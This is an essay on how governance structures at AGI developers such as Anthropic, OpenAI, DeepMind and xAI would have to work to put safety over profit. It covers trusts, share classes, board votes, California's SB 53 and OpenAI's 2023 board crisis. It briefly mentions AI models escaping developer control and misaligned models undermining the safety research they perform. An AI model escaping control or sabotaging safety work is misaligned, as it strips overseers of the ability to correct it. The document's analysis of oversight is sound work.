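# Safety-first governance at AI labs: what it would require of a company building AGI

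## What a safety-first AGI company would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind all say they aim to build it. Safety-first governance means the ownership arrangements, rules, offices and outside checks that would stop such a company from giving up safety when safety becomes expensive.

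Schuett and colleagues (2023) concede in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that the definition of AGI is loose. OpenAI's charter uses a different one, based on whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Lawmakers have been more exact about a related term, "frontier developer", which broadly means a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. California's SB 53, an AI safety disclosure law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

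Catastrophic risk is the risk of the most severe harms, such as those from mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI. SB 53 sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

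"Safety-first" has no legal definition. A workable one is that the company's structure, and not only its leaders' goodwill, makes it choose safety over commercial gain when the two conflict. Fixing a flaw because customers would otherwise leave is useful, but it doesn't show what the company's priorities are. Those show only when following a safety rule would lose the company money, time or market position.

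This standard is stricter than the duty Anthropic has accepted in law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes a duty to "balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. Directors with this duty may sometimes favor stockholders' financial interests over the other two.

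### Why goodwill is not enough

Anthropic's founders did not want to rely on good intentions alone, so they looked for a legal design that would commit the company to safety while still letting investors profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Someone can sincerely hold that belief and still face other pressures.

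Competitors are the most obvious of these. At a workshop that Schuett's team held in May 2023, participants described a collective action problem in which a lab might trade profit for safety only if the other labs did too. They also mentioned the idea that if "we" do not get there first, a less responsible actor will. One company's restraint may not lower total risk if its rivals carry on, so this idea is hard to dismiss. It also appears in written policy. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

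Investors are a second source of pressure, which a stock market listing makes more public. *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* (Straight Arrow News) describes a likely scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger model, analysts judge Anthropic slow and too safe, and the next earnings call turns hostile. Public benefit status could also lead some investors to value the stock lower, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Both are forecasts about a company that had not yet listed, so they show only that investors would have a motive to apply pressure.

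Staff who hold shares have the same incentive. An engineer whose savings are in company stock bears part of the financial loss from any delay they recommend. Employers can also threaten to take equity away. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they criticized it. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public. Until then, Saunders argues, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its internal safety advisory group and then pressured that person into silence.

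Leaders also judge their own work. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong. This problem has grown now that AI does some of the checking. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work.

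The last reason is that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Anthropic spent about 69,800 words of its prospectus on risk, roughly 30% of the document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that these pages cover the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform shareholders, so the complaint is really that the public has no equivalent document. But one of Anthropic's warnings, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, does bear on outsiders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. Beyond that point the victims bear the loss, and no price signal reaches the people deciding whether to take the risk.

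### What experts agreed on in 2023

Schuett and colleagues made an early attempt to list what such companies should do. In April and May 2023, they invited 92 experts to take a survey, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. The only practice without majority agreement was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, which 42.1% agreed with.

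Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, many were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic. None of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation, but the other 18 respondents stayed anonymous.

| Practice | Respondents who agreed | Mean rating, lab staff | Mean rating, others |
|---|---|---|---|
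| Assess risks before deployment | 98.0% | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92.2% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Have a board risk committee | 81.1% | 1.61 | 1.08 |
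| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 0.87 | 1.32 |

Lab staff were more favorable than outsiders toward the listed practices overall, but less favorable toward several of the most restrictive ones, including pausing and registering training runs with a government. This pattern is suggestive at best, because none of the differences on single practices was statistically significant, and lab staff were more favorable than others toward board risk committees.

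The wording also contributed to the high agreement. Respondents endorsed pausing "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" without having to say which capabilities, who decides, or how long the pause lasts. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that abstract phrasing probably raised the scores, that they chose respondents partly from people they knew, and that they never asked for reasons. Outside reviewers raised similar points in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, which praised the paper but questioned its sampling and the gap between agreeing with a practice in principle and carrying it out. One criticism was that the survey results could not support the paper's conclusion that labs needed better risk governance. This criticism is fair, because a poll about what labs should do is not evidence of what they were doing.

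Several of the survey's proposals have become routine. When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, it found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large frontier developers must now publish and follow such a framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, is also getting more attention. Treating it like a public release ranked 45th of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey. Large developers must now regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal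 use, by default every three months. But the statute still lets each developer set its own danger thresholds, so the company largely decides when to stop.

### Two fuller accounts

A list of practices leaves open how they should work together and what a developer should do when they conflict with racing. Saunders starts with a definition of racing, under which a developer is racing whenever it does something that would be bad for others and justifies it by claiming that its own victory is better for the world than a rival's. Saunders then gives eight principles, two of which cover high-risk decisions in general. Under these two, a developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can, at minimum involving people with no money or power at stake, and should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

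Saunders ranks that evidence from strongest to weakest. Mathematical proof would be best, but it is out of reach. Solid theory comes next, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If a system has behaved dangerously and its developers have patched that one behavior without understanding it, the evidence ranks near the bottom. "Vibes", a general impression that the model seems fine, come last.

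Four more principles deal with racing. The company should write down in advance the conditions for leaving the race, keep accurate intelligence on how close rivals are, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A company that leaves the race need not close, since it could turn to making models of fixed capability more reliable. The last two principles are to give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account, and to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles, in which case the safest default is to resign.

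The required margin is the rule's weak point. Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risk, while ten times might. Nobody can estimate the costs and benefits of AGI to within a factor of ten, so an honest developer applying this rule would hardly ever proceed, and a careless one would choose estimates that let it go ahead. The requirement for review by people without a stake is easier to apply, because outsiders can check who took part.

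Hastings-Woodhouse supplies more of the machinery, though for a different kind of organization. The proposal imagines that the US government has taken AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. It has seven safety features:

- channels for reporting danger and dissent
- protocols for pausing
- a board with binding authority
- separate teams for internal audit and for estimating risk
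- a division to track rival countries and plan for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on the use of AI to automate research

The most detailed proposal is the pause protocol, which would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a single designated contact, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The person would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this invites sabotage by anyone who wants the project to fail. Staff could instead request a pause that others must review quickly, which would make sabotage harder but delay the response to an emergency.

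Planned checkpoints would supplement the emergency brake. The technical team would present a safety case before training, after the first phase of training, before internal deployment and before any expansion of a model's permissions. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can yet write a watertight case for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A company that copied this design would therefore be agreeing to stop at some point, probably with rivals close behind. A government project could apply one set of thresholds without domestic competitors, and its board would get its authority from Congress. A company has neither advantage, and whoever controls its charter can usually change its board's powers.

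### Four questions for any safety rule

Both accounts are mainly about power and whether it survives pressure. Four questions can test this for any particular mechanism: Who holds the power? What triggers it? Who can override or remove it? Has it ever held when that required a significant sacrifice from the company?

Suppose a company requires its head of safety to approve every new model before release. This kind of required approval is called a release gate. The rule formally gives the head of safety the power to block a release, but if the chief executive sets that person's pay and can dismiss them, the chief executive can take that power away.

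The rule applies only when the company releases a new model, so it would not cover an upgrade to an old model or months of internal deployment. It also doesn't specify what evidence is needed for approval, so approval could rest on a good impression alone. The chief executive could override the rule by replacing the head of safety or deleting the rule itself, and would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

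Suppose the head of safety has approved eight models in a row, all on schedule. A strict review of safe models would produce that record, but so would a review that never blocks a release. Then a rival announces a launch, and the ninth model fails a test for help with biological weapons. The repair will take six weeks and cost the company a large contract. If the company delays the release and the head of safety still has the job a year later, the company has shown once that it will follow its rule when doing so is expensive. If management relabels the model an "upgrade" and ships it, the company has followed the letter of its rule but put the launch ahead of safety.

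Better drafting would help with the first three questions. The company could give the decision to directors who own no shares, extend it to upgrades and internal use, require a written safety case, and make the board publish any override. No one would know whether the new rule would hold against a large contract until one was at stake.

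## Ownership, charters and trusts that let a board put safety first

A company's directors can delay a model, replace the chief executive or refuse a takeover bid. Whether they would do so for safety depends partly on their legal duties and partly on who can vote them out. In an ordinary company, those duties favor shareholders, who can also vote the directors out.

### What directors owe shareholders

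Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can elect and remove directors, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties (legal obligations of care and loyalty). When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it observed that only shareholders have these rights, so all the main forms of accountability push directors toward shareholders' financial interests. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock, which gives them a personal reason to care about its price.

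Directors still have room to be cautious in day-to-day decisions. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, and a board that delays a dangerous product can argue that a disaster would ruin the company. That argument is harder to make when a buyer offers cash for the company.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to illustrate the problem. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, in his view they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could have weighed the effect on the public against the price.

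A Delaware court had ruled similarly in 2010, in *eBay v. Newmark*. The controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, had adopted a takeover defense to protect its public-service culture. The court struck down the defense because directors of a for-profit company must promote its value to stockholders. Directors of an AI company with an ordinary charter would face the same difficulty if they wanted to refuse a high bid from a reckless buyer.

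### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of other affected people and the company's stated public purpose, but the law does not assign weights to the three. Delaware's statute also protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that someone of sound judgment would have approved.

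Suppose one board delays a model for six weeks and loses a large contract, while another reads the same test results and releases on schedule. Both have probably met their duty. The PBC form therefore makes it legally safer for directors to hold back a model, but does little to force them to. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form gives directors legal latitude but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company or align their incentives with the public's.

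Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware statute, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough. A pension fund could easily own that many. Someone injured by a model who owned no stock would need some other legal ground to sue.

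A court or a shareholder would also struggle to measure the benefit. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic had wide leeway to choose how to judge whether it was helping society. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". These are goals for the whole world, so missing one would not prove that the directors had neglected their duty. Earlier publicly traded PBCs offer little guidance, since they include an eyewear company, an insurer and a software developer, all far smaller than Anthropic.

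Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation give up that status by an ordinary majority vote of stockholders, once its board has proposed the change. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a benefit corporation, the Nevada equivalent, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up the status in 2024.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's first major investment documents in 2021. The company revised the design for two years before creating the trust.

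The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which nobody else may hold. Anthropic merged the 1,000 Class T shares into one in September 2026. The share carries no right to profits and never expires. At first, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise over time or as the company raised money. They now elect four of seven and can remove the directors they elect.

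Under Delaware law, the arrangement is a purpose trust because the trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The purpose matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit while balancing the interests of stockholders and other affected people. The public cannot sue to enforce it. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

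Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Each trustee serves a one-year term, which the others can renew without limit. Short terms let the trustees drop an ineffective colleague quickly, but a trustee who annoys the other four may also lose their seat.

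Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Under the terms its lawyers described in 2023, the company may sometimes refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. The company must also warn the trustees before it takes some major steps. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice doesn't let the trustees block a deal, but it gives them time to persuade the directors they elected, or to replace them, before the deal goes through.

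*The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, reports that the trustees can now also request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, its periodic published assessments of the overall risk from its models. Such a review could give the trustees grounds to act that do not depend on management's account. But requesting one does not hold back a model while the reviewers work.

Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can advise the board, appoint directors who agree, or remove directors who don't, but cannot order the company to withhold the model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss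 magazine Bilanz, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense.

### How others can change or end the trust

The 2023 design had three routes for changing the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
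- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

The second route is no longer available under its own terms, because the trustees now have that power. The trust's lawyers called the third a failsafe. Its threshold rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that it should be easy for Anthropic to correct an experiment early on but hard to abandon one when the stakes are high.

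For three years the public could not read the agreement containing these rules. Loops complained in early October 2026 that the charter had no override clause, so any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its prospectus later that month, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

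After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The employees' power to do so comes from Class E, another new class of stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Rijo adds that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock.

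This override is harder to use than one the founders could trigger alone, because they would have to win over their staff. Many employees joined the company for its mission and might defend the trust. But most of them, like the founders, also own ordinary stock. People who gain when the share price rises can therefore overrule trustees whose main qualification is that they don't.

### The founders' half of the vote

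Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The listing left the trust's four board seats in place and gave the founders control over almost all other shareholder decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
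|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
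| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |

The founders' 50.1% applies to votes on general matters, which are separate from the vote in which the trust elects a board majority. General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share decides all of these votes if they agree among themselves, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The prospectus warns ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

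The founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together would amount to roughly a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements, according to Rijo.

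Two rules limit the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

At that point the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year, which slows both a hostile takeover and the removal of a careless board.

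Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter normally requires the board's approval and then a shareholder vote. A buyer making a Twitter-style offer for Anthropic would therefore have to persuade both the board, whose majority the trust elects, and the founders. But delaying a model or dismissing the chief executive is ordinarily up to the board alone, so the trust's four directors could do either over the founders' objections. The founders could not use their votes to prevent this, although they might be able to rally employees to overrule the trust afterward.

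Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts. After the listing, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published agreement. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was still to come after the listing. A long safety pause that cut revenue could put some of that money at risk, and directors would know that when they voted. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

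### Counting the votes on a seven-seat board

Suppose safety staff want to delay a model by six weeks and management disagrees. If the three directors not elected by the trust oppose the delay, it passes 4–3 only if all four trust-elected directors support it. Those four have the same balancing duty as the other directors and don't have to vote as the trustees would like, so any of them may conclude in good faith that the delay is unnecessary.

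The trust had less weight on the board for much of 2026. By loops' count in early October, it had filled only three of its four seats. Its appointees were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president) and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

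With six directors, the same dispute would end 3–3. The charter then in force gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, provided the chief executive was also a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could have voted against the delay as a director and then defeated it with the tie-breaking vote. For more than four months, the trust had the legal right to a majority but could not have outvoted management, even if all its directors had agreed.

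The trustees could have solved this by appointing someone. They did not cause Kreps's departure, and a careful search takes time, but the delay shows how easily a formal majority can lapse without anyone overruling it.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. The board still has seven seats, four of which belong to the trust. Investors previously had a seat of their own, but the founders' 50.1% now decides the elections for all three remaining seats, so no outside investor can fill one without the founders' support. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also requires an additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

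An empty trust seat remains a weakness whatever the charter's rule on ties. A chief executive with a casting vote wins a 3–3 split. If nobody has a casting vote, a tied motion normally fails, so a tie blocks a release that needs the board's approval but allows one that management can make unless the board objects. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, as saying he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for such release decisions to go to the board. Without that requirement, management's decision would stand unless a majority of directors intervened.

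### Is the trust too weak, or too close to the founders?

Critics doubt the trust's power because, under the rules already described, the trustees can act only through directors, their majority is one vote, and others can overrule them. Critics also doubt, because of who the trustees are, that they would use the power they have.

Frazier calls entrusting such consequential decisions to five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thinks the founders' role in choosing the original trustees could have preserved the company's mission, but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the original five still serving in October 2026. The trustees have had the power to choose all later trustees.

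The trust was designed to have some closeness to the company. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments, and the trust's lawyers defended a "close working relationship" as a balance to independence. The trustees decide on appointments, but a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, a founder, now receives notice of them. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's report explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. A trust meant to keep the founders in check has thus allowed a founder to sit on the committee.

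Mowshowitz has a different objection, which is that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. In October 2026 the four trustees were Shah; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer on the list.

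The trustees are distinguished, and their careers don't depend on Anthropic's approval. Judgment about war, economic shocks and public health is also relevant to catastrophic risk. But a trustee who cannot tell a weak safety case from a strong one must rely on someone else's assessment, and management will usually have the most information. The right to outside review of Risk Reports could partly make up for this if the trustees use it before a release and choose the reviewers themselves.

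Anthropic's main reply to the charge that its trust is weak is that the trust is an experiment and may need correcting. It argued in 2023 that new arrangements rarely work the first time, so a design that nobody could correct would itself be a hazard. Critics of Ben & Jerry's have made a similar argument about the independent board that Unilever left in charge of the brand's social mission when it bought the ice cream maker. After the board stopped sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, according to Fortune (2026). One critic told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

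That example supports having some override, but it doesn't show who should hold it. Unilever's shareholders bore much of the cost of the ice cream dispute, so they had a fair claim to a say. If Anthropic released a dangerous model, many of the victims would have no shares and no vote. An override that required consent from a court or another disinterested body could correct a bad trustee without handing the decision to people who profit from a release.

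The trust is not known to have won a dispute over money. Its public acts have been appointments and a closing commentary in Anthropic's benefit report. It may not have needed a public fight, since directors who know the trustees can remove them might adjust their behavior in advance. But outsiders could not distinguish that from a trust that never challenged the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure. The trustees' response when a delay threatens the share price will be better evidence of the trust's influence than the terms of their agreement.

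### Developers under a parent or a single founder

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, no body comparable to Anthropic's trust separates the controlling owner from the people who build the models.

Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Such founder control is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control can help safety because a founder with a majority can accept a costly delay without fearing a shareholder revolt. The same founder can also end the delay and replace any director who objects. At Anthropic, the founders have similar control over general votes but cannot use it to remove the trust's four directors.

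xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Axios notes. An AI unit inside a larger business depends on the parent for money and computing power, and the parent's directors must consider its other businesses too. Musk controls the parent, so a safety officer at xAI who wanted to stop a release would have nowhere to appeal within the company if Musk disagreed.

DeepMind is the best-known case of an AI lab trying to gain independence from its owner. Google bought the London company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, and that Google had ended the talks. Among other ideas, DeepMind's founders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. According to the newspaper, staff learned that an ethics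 board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders asked for independence after selling the shares that might have secured it. Google had bought the company and was funding its research, and it had little reason to give up control of either. Anthropic's founders wrote the first version of their trust into the documents their early investors signed, when they could still make it a condition of taking the money.

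## Whether a board can use its power: OpenAI since 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the independence that DeepMind's founders had failed to get from Google. A charity controlled the whole business, and the charity's outside directors owned no shares in it. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. OpenAI has since changed its legal form, on conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated, and a board committee now has explicit authority to stop a release.

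### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit wholly owned a small company that managed the commercial entities, so the nonprofit's board governed them all. Microsoft owned 49% of the main operating company but had no seat on that board.

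The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, and had no duty to maximize profit. Investors and employees accepted this in writing when they took their stakes. They also agreed to a cap on their returns, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. The operating company's agreement said the company might never make a profit and that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

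Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Five days in November

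On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement contained no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023). Three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

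By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives were also urging the directors to resign in favor of a new board, according to a staff letter quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman and Brockman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

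On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit, The Guardian reported. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote in their letter, which FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reproduced in part, that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). Almost all the staff eventually joined the threat.

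Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign as well unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the staff had suggested as a director, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

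Altman did not get his board seat back at first. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the new board.

### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. They found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

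The lawyers criticized the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They also faulted it for failing to foresee that the dismissal would destabilize the company. But they concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in public and had acted within their authority, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

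OpenAI never published the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their seats through the settlement. These are reasons to be cautious about the judgment that Altman's conduct did not require removal. But the summary agrees with what Toner said at the time about the cause of the dismissal. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow its work.

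Testimony in 2026 supported the claim about candor. It came in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who alleged that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

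When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about accusations from these three and McCauley that he had lied or misled people, Altman disagreed with them, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it did not decide who was telling the truth.

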